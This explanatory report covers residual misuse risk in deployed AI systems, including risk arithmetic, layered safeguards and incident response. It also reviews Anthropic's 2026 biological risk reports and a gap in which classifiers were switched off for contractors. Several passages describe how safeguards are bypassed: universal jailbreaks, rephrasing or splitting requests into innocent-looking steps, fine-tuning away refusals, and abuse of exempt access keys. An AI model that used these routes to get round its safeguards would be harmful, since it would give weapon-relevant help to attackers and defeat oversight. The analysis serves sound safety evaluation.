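# Residual misuse risk in deployed AI systems and how incident reports are used to reduce it

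## What residual misuse risk is and how an incident can reduce it

Residual misuse risk is the risk of deliberate harm that remains after a developer has added safeguards to an AI system and released it. Misuse is the deliberate use of the system to cause harm or break the developer's rules, such as by writing malware, running a fraud, or making sexual images of a real person. The term excludes accidents and harm from a system that malfunctions without anyone directing it. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or banning an account.

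No known set of safeguards stops every attempt at misuse. Developers said in 2026 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, is not achievable. Releasing a capable system therefore leaves some risk of misuse, called residual misuse risk. Evidence of real misuse can help reduce this risk if the developer finds the misuse, works out what went wrong and changes something in response.

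### Inherent and residual risk

In general risk management, inherent risk is the danger in an activity before any controls are applied, and residual risk is the danger left once controls are in place. Driving carries a risk of injury, and seat belts lower it, but people wearing seat belts still die in crashes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Some risk managers use "inherent risk" to mean the current level of risk under existing controls. The no-controls sense is more useful for AI misuse because a developer can test a model with its safeguards switched off and then on.

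NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for developers of large general-purpose models, applies the idea of residual risk to AI. ("Dual-use" means that the same abilities serve legitimate and harmful ends.) It treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its magnitude. The developer starts with threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, for which tasks, and how harm would follow. The developer then adds safeguards, tests them, and assesses the risk again. The remaining risk is the residual risk, and this assessment should shape whether and how the developer releases the model. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk measured before release and the risk expected in real-world use, because attackers keep learning after release. NIST states that following the guidance does not guarantee that a model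 won't be misused.

Residual risk is specific to a particular combination of model, safeguards and users. The same model can pose a different risk when anyone with an email address can use it than when only a few vetted laboratories have access. The risk also depends on factors outside the AI system. Someone planning a poisoning, for example, still has to obtain the poison, so controls on physical materials may do more to prevent the crime than anything in the software.

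### Marginal and absolute risk

Developers also disagree about what to compare the remaining risk with. Marginal risk is the risk one developer's system adds to what other systems already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk the world would face if every developer acted the same way. The two can differ widely. If five companies each sell a model that gives the same help with a dangerous task, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change little, even though the total risk remains the same.

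Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses both absolute risk and its own share of that risk in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For each threat, it commits to analysing the remaining absolute risk, which it describes as the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". If it finds the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to bring absolute risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument has force, but every developer could use it at the same time to justify carrying on.

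Marginal risk, the risk a model adds, has to be measured against a baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models whose parameters anyone can download, treats this risk as minimal where a model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but notes that most evaluations still do not measure systematically against such a baseline. If developers instead compare each release with whatever is already on the market, the baseline moves with each release, and a long run of small increases can pass one at a time while the total risk climbs.

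### The arithmetic of misuse

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, gives misuse a formula of its own:

E[L | A] = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, controls) × E[S | success]

Here L is the loss from misuse, A is the system as configured (the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards) and S is the severity of the harm. The expected loss is the chance that somebody attempts misuse, times the chance that the attempt succeeds against the controls in place, times the average harm from a successful attempt. Srivastava uses a separate formula for technical failure because misuse can do harm even when every component works as designed.

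Suppose people attempt some kind of misuse 10,000 times in a year. The safeguards block 99% of attempts immediately, and later monitoring catches 80% of the rest before they cause harm, which leaves 20 uncaught. If attempts rise to 50,000 and the safeguards and monitoring catch the same proportions, 100 go uncaught.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Blocked on the spot (99%) | 9,900 | 49,500 |
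| Past the block | 100 | 500 |
| Caught before harm (80% of those) | 80 | 400 |
| Successful | 20 | 100 |

The developer could truthfully report that it stopped 99% of attempts in both years, even though harm rose fivefold. To get back to 20 successes, it would have to raise the blocking rate from 99% to 99.8%, which sounds like a small improvement but means cutting the share of attempts that succeed to a fifth. Attempts can rise because the model has more users or because it has become more useful to criminals. Srivastava points out that the chance of an attempt changes with the system and its controls, so an estimate holds only for the version and level of effort tested. A jailbreak posted on a public forum may increase both the number of attempts and their success rate.

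The 80% in the table is assumed to apply to attempts that had already got past the block, which are the hardest to measure. If the developer had instead measured the monitoring on misuse attempts in general and found that it missed 20%, multiplying 1% by 20% would be valid only if the two safeguards failed independently. Without knowing whether they do, the developer can conclude only that the chance of both failing lies between zero and the smaller of the two failure rates, a standard bound that Srivastava recommends for such cases. Here that means between 0 and 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, with 20 only one possibility. Assuming independence is risky because a disguise that fools one safeguard may well fool another built from the same data.

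Differences in severity cause another problem. If 19 of the 20 successes are spam and the other is a serious step towards a weapon, their average describes neither. For harms as severe as the weapon case, Srivastava asks for a separate stress scenario, which assumes a severe but plausible event, without assigning it a probability, and tests whether the organisation could withstand it.

When testing finds no successful misuse, Srivastava's rule is that the assessor should record residual risk as an upper bound or explicitly abstain, and never silently record it as zero. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) with confidence c. At 95% confidence, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. So if a red team (people the developer authorises to attack its safeguards) fails 299 times in a row, then at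 this confidence level up to 100 attempts a year could still succeed out of 10,000. Supporting the 0.2% in the table would take about 1,500 clean trials, and these would have to resemble real attacks. That is a generous assumption, because real attackers learn from each refusal.

An abstention is a written statement that nobody has the data for an estimate. It stops readers from taking a missing estimate as evidence of safety. Srivastava says nobody has yet validated R-BED in practice. The statistics don't depend on that validation, but it is not yet known whether this kind of record-keeping leads to better release decisions.

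### Why every safeguard leaves a remainder

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, surveyed the available measures and their known weaknesses in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The main reason to use several measures is that their weaknesses differ.

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, but dual use limits how much can be removed. The biology needed to help with vaccines overlaps with the biology of making a pathogen more dangerous, and removing all of it would make the model far less useful to legitimate scientists. A filtered model may also piece together a dangerous answer from harmless information, and a user can restore the missing knowledge by including it in the prompt or training the model further.

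According to the Frontier Model Forum, refusal training teaches a model to decline requests without removing the underlying capability, and a user who can retrain the model can sometimes undo it with a few dozen harmful examples. Attackers also try to get around refusals by rephrasing a request, splitting it into innocent-looking steps or putting it in another context. Developers can patch each trick as it appears, but patching makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, such as ordinary medical questions.

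Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block or flag the ones that look dangerous. They miss some dangerous content and block some that is harmless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 10,000 attempts sit among 100 million harmless requests, and that the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand. It then stops 9,900 attempts at misuse and 100,000 harmless requests, or about ten harmless requests for every attempt at misuse. A stricter setting would catch more misuse but also block more harmless requests, so at some point the developer stops tightening it. Part of the residual risk therefore depends on how much inconvenience the developer chooses to impose on legitimate users. The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across most requests in a dangerous field.

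Access limits apply to users rather than to individual requests. They include identity checks, reserving stronger features for vetted customers, and releasing a system in stages. These measures reduce privacy and exclude some honest researchers, and an attacker who takes over a trusted account gains its privileges. Offline monitoring, the analysis of stored conversations after the event, can reveal patterns that a real-time classifier misses, but by then the user already has the answer. It also requires the company to keep records that many users would rather it didn't. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but they work slowly and can handle few cases. An account ban blocks only that account, and its owner may open another.

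The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes all current techniques as flawed, but layers of them as much stronger protection. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where layers also help to the extent that they fail on different attempts. Many of the layers also depend on the developer running the model itself. Once the parameters are public, users can run the model on private hardware, where the developer can't monitor or ban them.

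### What OpenAI had learned by 2022

Learning from incidents matters partly because predictions made without them can be badly wrong. OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to its language models in June 2020. It expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for influence operations, by writing misleading political material, and it also prepared for people to write malware with Codex, its programming model.

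OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. These included spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

OpenAI expected misuse to resemble earlier influence operations, in which people wrote long misleading texts by hand, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study of longer output then showed that the cap had hardly any effect on violations of its rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. Public benchmarks also often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice, with prompts unlike those of real users, so it built its own evaluations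 and classifiers. It admitted that it had been slower where it had no clear policy on a kind of misuse.

This is OpenAI's account of its own work, and it gives no rates, so readers can't tell what share of the misuse OpenAI caught. OpenAI also asked which incidents it might still be failing to detect. The account is still persuasive evidence that predictions can be wrong, since OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that its own were. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later turned this experience into a principle called iterative deployment, in which the developer learns from the current system how to make the next one safe. But the incidents that developers learn from harm other people. That may be tolerable for spam but not for a biological weapon, where developers have to learn from near misses, such as blocked attempts and jailbreaks that testers find first.

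### From an incident to a lower risk

An incident, broadly defined, is an event in which someone misuses an AI system or a safeguard against misuse fails. European and American laws have their own definitions. An incident lowers risk only if every step of a feedback loop is completed: detection, triage, investigation, immediate response, a changed safeguard, a new test and a revised risk estimate.

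A company may learn of misuse from a classifier's flag, offline monitoring, an outside researcher, a victim or the police. Misuse that nobody notices produces no incident report, so the number of recorded incidents is a minimum. That number is also a poor guide to trends, because a company that improves its monitoring will record more incidents even if misuse stays flat.

Triage means sorting the flags by urgency and choosing which ones a person should read. It fails when serious cases get lost among many false alarms, or when the company has never decided what counts as serious. For example, a threat of violence that fits no existing category may sit in a queue meant for spam.

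Investigators then try to establish what happened: whether the attempt succeeded, which safeguard failed, whether the same person holds other accounts, and how much uplift the model gave, meaning how much more the person could do with it than with other available tools. The developer usually sees only the conversation, not what the person did afterwards, and the person may have used another company's product for the rest of the plan. If the incident file records only "user banned" and no cause, the next team can learn very little from it. *RiskLens* (2026), a study of how people use past incidents to assess new AI products, suggests that an old case is useful only with an explanation of why the same failure could happen in the new setting.

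The immediate response limits the damage. The developer may ban accounts, block a pattern of requests, withdraw a feature or the whole model, or call the police. In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic described adjusting the model's prompting to reinforce its safety constraints as a stopgap for jailbreaks it could not patch at once. Responses go wrong when nobody on duty has the authority to act, or when a hurried block shuts out legitimate users and the company quietly lifts it a week later. Filing a report with a regulator is a separate task. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

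A lasting repair changes a safeguard, such as by retraining a classifier on the new pattern, rewriting a policy or narrowing access. In 2024, Anthropic planned to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, incident response, red-teaming and outsiders rewarded for reporting flaws. The common mistake is to fix only the specific instance, which blocks the exact prompt but not a paraphrase of it.

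Only a new test can show whether a fix holds, and a test that just replays the original attack will pass but prove almost nothing. Srivastava treats every fix as a new claim that needs its own evidence, and for grave harms he wants someone outside the team that made the fix to check it. He counts an incident as learned from only once it has changed the evaluation, for instance by adding a scenario or removing old evidence that the incident discredited.

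The last step, revising the risk estimate, is the easiest to skip because users don't notice when it is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' published safety policies, gives one of them zero for having no mechanism to take in risks found after deployment. Even developers who want to revise their estimates have no settled method for doing so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists combining incident reports, usage data and test results into one model of risk as an unsolved problem, and describes the public incident databases as voluntary and poorly connected.

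An honest revision can also make risk appear to have risen when it has fallen. In the first year of the example, the developer estimated 20 successes. Suppose an investigation finds that there were 60, because monitoring caught only 40% of the attempts that got past the block, not the assumed 80%. The developer then retrains its classifier, which cuts the number of attempts that get past the block from 100 to 50. Monitoring still misses 60% of those, leaving 30 successes a year. The published estimate therefore rises from 20 to 30, even though the real number of successes has fallen from 60 to 30.

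## Anthropic's February 2026 report on biological misuse risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the catastrophic risk from all Claude models, taking their safeguards into account. One of the four threats it covers is that individuals or small groups could use Claude to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". It published most of its reasoning, so outsiders can see which steps rest on tests and which on the company's judgement.

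### From weak models to working safeguards

Until May 2025, AI companies argued that their models could not give dangerous help with a biological weapon, so they did not have to show that their safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic gave up this argument when it released Claude Opus 4 that month, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make such a weapon. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said much the same about their models in July and August, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog.

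The new argument is harder to sustain because a safeguard that holds in testing may fail as soon as somebody finds a new jailbreak, whereas a model that lacks a skill in testing will usually still lack it a month later. According to the post, Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence of robust safeguards, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI had not explained what its "filters" were. The post also raised the concern that some companies' protections seemed adequate when switched on, but outsiders could not tell whether they were on all the time.

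Anthropic first made the case for its safeguards in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Its policy at the time required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" Claude's knowledge of weapons. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reading might require it to cover unlikely routes too. It did not estimate the probability of an attack because, it said, there were no solid real-world statistics to base an estimate on.

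### The rules for risk reports

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic must explain how the harm could occur, what tests show about the models, which safeguards it uses and how well they work, and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose any noteworthy departure from the safeguards described in its previous report.

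Anthropic's experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board, then receive the report. They have to approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its marginal risk is small.

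Anthropic may cut passages from the public version for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety. From the biology section, it cut one of eight ways an attacker might get help, a whole subsection on safeguards, and various details. Version 3 requires outside review only if the cuts prevent readers from judging the conclusion and the model is "highly capable", which for now means able to speed up AI research dramatically. A model could therefore be very dangerous in biology without triggering a review. METR, an independent evaluator, did review the separate section on automated research. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence.

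In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". They still thought the reports were a real gain, since no other leading developer gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. They also wrote that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would oblige it to adopt very burdensome protections or even pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high.

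By July 2026 Anthropic had revised these rules several times. It must now disclose the existence of every cut and aims to give a brief reason for each, and the Trust can demand an outside review of any section, including the one on biology. But version 3 had promised the uncut report to all staff with regular clearance, while the July version guarantees it to only 200 employees, with a lightly cut version for the rest.

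### A novice who needs months of help

The biology assessment starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. Anthropic is mainly worried about people with modest resources who want to commit mass murder but lack the expertise to make a weapon. It gives priority to pathogens that could start a pandemic. It would probably take many chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Nuclear and radiological weapons depend more on getting materials than on knowledge.

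Making a biological weapon takes months, so Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore considers "highly effective universal jailbreaks" the most dangerous, because they leave the model's answers detailed and correct and could help a novice with most of the project. A jailbreak that works on a single question, or only until Anthropic blocks it, would help with one part. Anthropic notes that people can easily find these universal jailbreaks for most AI models that have no classifiers.

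A novice might get a full plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help. Anthropic says it has no confident view on this, but it expects people with months to spend to gain far more from ongoing advice than from a single session. If that is wrong, Anthropic still expects its safeguards to reduce the risk, though it is less confident that they would.

### What the capability tests found

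In the main test, a controlled trial, participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. The internet-only group scored 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that would call for ASL-3, its stricter set of protections. Participants with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times the internet-only score.

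Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but the result was uncertain. Anthropic gives its score as 63% plus or minus 13 points. If the control score is treated as exact, that range is 2.0 to about 3.0 times the control score, which includes the threshold. Applying ASL-3 anyway was the cautious choice. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a higher score did not mean a workable plan.

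Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned Opus 4 over three days. They found that the model substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made errors serious enough to stop many people from succeeding.

Both tests used Opus 4, released nine months earlier, rather than Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the February report covers. Anthropic now reserves these expensive trials for weaker models whose level of protection is in doubt, and automatically applies ASL-3 protections to its strongest models. That is a sensible way to decide which safeguards a model needs, but the remaining risk also depends on how much an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. Nobody had measured that for Opus 4.6 in a trial with people.

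The automated tests suggest that the models' capabilities relevant to biological misuse had grown. Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on one long virology task, above the ASL-3 threshold of 0.8, and beat the human baseline on all four of Anthropic's sets of laboratory questions. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the ASL-3 models reached 48%, while human experts average 22%.

Anthropic says it is still significantly uncertain how much danger these scores represent. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagree about how far written advice can replace hands-on laboratory skill. The tests also use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, since nobody can safely run the real ones. The planning trial lasted two days, while in Anthropic's threat model the danger comes from months of help, so the trial provides little evidence about the main scenario. If anything, it supports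 the alternative that Anthropic considers less likely, since a short period with Claude more than doubled the quality of the plans.

### The safeguards and the gaps they leave

Models at ASL-2, the lower level of protection, rely mainly on refusal training and usage rules. ASL-3 adds Constitutional Classifiers, which block information needed to make a weapon in real time. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

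Much of the evidence that the classifiers work dates from 2025. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that gave nearly as much detail as an unprotected model.

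Customers never used those versions. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. In automated tests, however, the version it was preparing to release blocked 98.3% of a collection of jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the version that had survived the 3,000 hours. These jailbreaks were already known, and a new one might be more effective.

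Anthropic also argues that jailbreaking a model tends to make its answers worse. In the public challenge, jailbroken answers contained fewer of the relevant details than an unprotected model's answers on seven of the eight questions. Part of the gap may exist only because testers moved on once an answer was good enough to pass. A trial with 24 novices is better evidence. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model plus a working jailbreak built by an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group at planning how to acquire a virus, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. The trial was small and tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that the result holds for other jailbreaks.

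Anthropic lets some customers use Claude without the classifiers, which would block their legitimate work, after vetting them by hand. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them. A version of Claude for the US government is available without classifiers to anyone with a Secret or Top Secret clearance and access to the secure networks, and millions of people hold such clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees rather than to the whole organisation, which leaves fewer exempt accounts to steal. A dishonest employee or a thief with an exempt customer's access key would still not have to defeat the classifiers. Anthropic considers this unlikely but "not implausible", and expects to grant more exemptions over time.

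Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to find jailbreaks before criminals do. Approved hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. The top reward for a new universal jailbreak is $45,000, up from $26,000 in May 2025. If finding one still takes about 50 hours, that comes to $900 an hour. On average, more than 100 hackers a month have taken part. The programme shows how hard the classifiers are to beat for people who want the reward, but someone who wants a weapon, or who can sell a jailbreak privately for more, has no reason to join. Anthropic watches for signs that jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

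Anthropic also hires firms to search public forums and hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and leaked access keys, especially those of exempt customers. By February 2026, these firms had found no universal jailbreak in private spaces. Anthropic says it can't tell whether there were none to find or the firms failed to get into the places where people trade them.

Offline monitoring could have helped with this uncertainty. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to use it partly to find jailbreaks in actual use and to measure how often people found new ones. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this work because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". Anthropic does not explain whether the monitoring produced too many false alarms, too few findings, or findings that nobody could act on. Any of these might justify the decision. But the bounty covers volunteers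 and the searches cover what people post or sell, so both would probably miss a customer who found a jailbreak and told nobody.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, its response depends on how widely known and effective the jailbreak is, what a fix would cost, and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. Laboratory results from 2025 suggested that fixes could be fast. Anthropic used a language model to generate variations on known attacks, retrained a classifier on them, and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took less than an hour and evaluation another hour or two, though deployment could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions on one set of advanced biology problems, 21.5%, up from 17.9%. A jailbreak that exposed a more basic weakness could take weeks or months to fix.

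All of this assumes that the attacker has not stolen the model's parameters. Anthropic believes that most attackers would find this difficult, but does not claim to be protected against sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. The AI Lab Watch post criticised the exclusion of insiders because an outsider may be able to hack an insider's account.

### How Anthropic reached its rating

Anthropic reasons that its ASL-2 models are too weak to add much risk, even without working safeguards. To misuse the stronger models, a novice would need a highly effective universal jailbreak or some other lasting way around the classifiers. Public jailbreaks of that kind appear to be rare, and each of the other routes seems unlikely. The evidence for these steps varies considerably.

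| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| ASL-2 models add little risk | Tests, though Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on a virology task where the ASL-3 threshold is 0.8 |
| A novice needs help for weeks or months | Judgement, after consulting experts |
| Universal jailbreaks are hard to find | Tests with people, mostly on earlier classifiers |
| Jailbreaks make answers worse | Limited tests, including the trial with 24 people |
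| Public universal jailbreaks are rare | None known since May 2025 |
| Anthropic can fix jailbreaks quickly | Laboratory tests, but slower results in practice |
| Theft, private jailbreaks and abuse of exemptions are unlikely | Mostly judgement |
| The rating also holds for the whole industry | Judgement, with no separate evidence |

The record on public jailbreaks was better than Anthropic had predicted. In May 2025 it expected highly effective ones to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and by February 2026 it knew of none. This is meaningful evidence, because Anthropic should notice any jailbreak that anyone can find with a web search. But even the forecast rate would give an attacker up to 9 to 18 days of access over a 90-day project, which is ample time for dozens of questions. Gaps in access protect the public only if the attacker needs answers as problems arise and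 can't save questions for a day when a jailbreak is available.

Private jailbreaks are harder to dismiss. Bounty participants and outside testers had found some, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but the fixes "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic didn't publish how many there were or how long each stayed open, so readers can't work out how long someone else who had found the same weakness could have used it. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also stop others that it hasn't discovered. That is plausible, and its laboratory results on later attacks support it, but attackers could still have used a weakness before it was fixed.

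Anthropic also considers an attacker who asks only innocent-looking questions and assembles the answers. It thinks this is unlikely to help the attacker much, because it designed the classifiers to limit such tactics. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic's document about a later model, warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The February report's threat model concerns novices, who would presumably be worse at this. Anthropic judges each route separately and doesn't estimate the chance that at least one of them works, which must be at least as high as the chance for the most likely route.

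Anthropic's "very low" risk rating has no number attached, so nobody outside the company can say what evidence would raise it to "low". Anthropic avoids numbers because it lacks real-world statistics, which is a good reason not to put a number on the chance of an attack. That reason applies much less to the time taken to fix a jailbreak or the number of universal jailbreaks found each month, both of which Anthropic could measure.

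Anthropic gives the same rating to its marginal risk and the absolute risk. The marginal claim is easier to defend, because an attacker can turn to other companies' models that have no classifiers. The absolute claim needs more support than the single sentence Anthropic gives it. Suppose five developers had equally good safeguards and each had a working universal jailbreak on one day in ten, independently of the others. An attacker who could use any of their models would find at least one working jailbreak on 41% of days. The total risk might still be very low, but that does not follow from each company's share being very low. The absolute rating also assumes that every developer is as careful as Anthropic, so even if correct, it would not describe the industry's actual risk.

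The whole argument also depends on the classifiers running wherever people use the stronger models. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds that offer Claude, to confirm that all of them block the same content. These checks covered the routes that customers use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic later downgraded the February rating after finding that the classifiers had not been running on its contractors' conversations with Claude.

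## The missing biological filters that changed Anthropic's risk rating

In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic assumed that its biological classifiers ran wherever people used its stronger models. On 14 August 2026, in its second *Risk Report*, it disclosed that the classifiers had been off for eleven months on the platforms where paid contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clear misuse. It still raised its February risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because the failure suggested that there might be other gaps it had not found.

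### One setting, two failures

AI developers pay large numbers of people to converse with their models and judge the answers, then train on those judgements. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people had this kind of access to Claude and generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the classifiers, and April 2026. The classifiers did not run on any of these exchanges, although most of the people could hold open-ended conversations in which they chose what to ask.

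The cause was a flag, a marker attached to traffic, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. A classifier normally blocks dangerous answers and leaves a record for reviewers, but the flag switched off both functions. In Anthropic's words, the flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so nobody could have found a dangerous conversation later without going back to the raw transcripts.

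Two safeguards give much less protection than their separate test results suggest if a single setting can disable both. If blocking misses 1% of attempts and review misses 20%, and they fail independently, only 0.2% of attempts get past both. On the contractors' platforms, one setting made both fail every time, so neither stopped anything.

The shared switch also made the failure hard to notice, because a platform with no alerts looks the same as one with no misuse. But some people on these platforms were red-teaming, which should have set off biological alerts fairly often, so months without any should have looked odd. Anthropic already used test prompts to compare its own service with the cloud versions. Running them through a contractor's account would probably have exposed the problem too, since they would not have been blocked.

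Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic wrote. CB-1 is its label for the threat from people with basic technical training who want to make a known type of weapon, the novices that the February assessment was mainly about. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Anthropic itself vetted customers by hand before it let them use Claude without the classifiers.

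### What the search of old conversations can show

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterward. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the eleven months, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read 92 of them.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
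|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. The French technology site Clubic reported the same figures and result.

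The evidence is good for the 62 conversations outside red-teaming, since people read all of them. The evidence from the sample of 30 is much weaker. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts is concerning, the true rate of concerning transcripts could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Because the sample came from a fixed pool of 378, the exact limit is slightly lower, at 34 transcripts, or 9%. So the reading rules out widespread misuse disguised as red-teaming, but it could easily have missed a few cases.

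With biological weapons, even a few cases matter. If one of the 378 transcripts came from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would miss it 92% of the time. If five did, the sample would still miss all of them about two times in three. Sampling so few transcripts is awkward here because Anthropic itself had named a red-teaming job as a likely route for attackers, and a dangerous question from a red-teamer looks like ordinary work. Reading all 378 transcripts would have taken about four times as much effort as reading the 92, which seems modest for an incident on this scale.

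None of this covers what Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The search went through the messages people had typed, so an attacker who asked only innocent-looking questions was more likely to escape notice than one who asked openly. Random sampling is very unlikely to settle how many such misses there were when misuse is rare. Someone could read 3,000 unflagged exchanges, find nothing, and still be unable to exclude a rate of 0.1%, which in 133 million exchanges would be 133,000 missed cases. It would be better to test the search on conversations with known contents. If Anthropic kept a list of the exercises in which it had asked red-teamers to seek biological information, the share that Sonnet 5 did not flag would give an estimate of its miss rate, at least for people who were not trying to hide.

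Anthropic also pointed out that most of the conversations were short, which fits its view that a novice would need help over weeks or months. But the length of a typical conversation is weak evidence about an attacker, who would not be typical, and a contractor could hold many short conversations. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, also disputes the view that a novice would need prolonged help, since someone held up by one or two specific obstacles might need only a single good answer to get past them.

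Still, probably nobody used the gap to work on a weapon. Very few people want to make one, and a contractor who did would first have had to discover that the filters were off. Both are reasons to expect little harm regardless of what the search found, and they probably deserve more weight than the sample of 30.

### The contractors' API key

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another failure on the same platforms. Some workers at firms that label data for Anthropic had exploited a weakness to get an API key, a credential that lets software use its models directly. They used the key to reach models unrelated to their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was not open to the public.

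According to Constantin, the route stayed open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of those weeks, with no classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Anthropic said nobody had taken the models' parameters, reached customer data or broken into its core networks.

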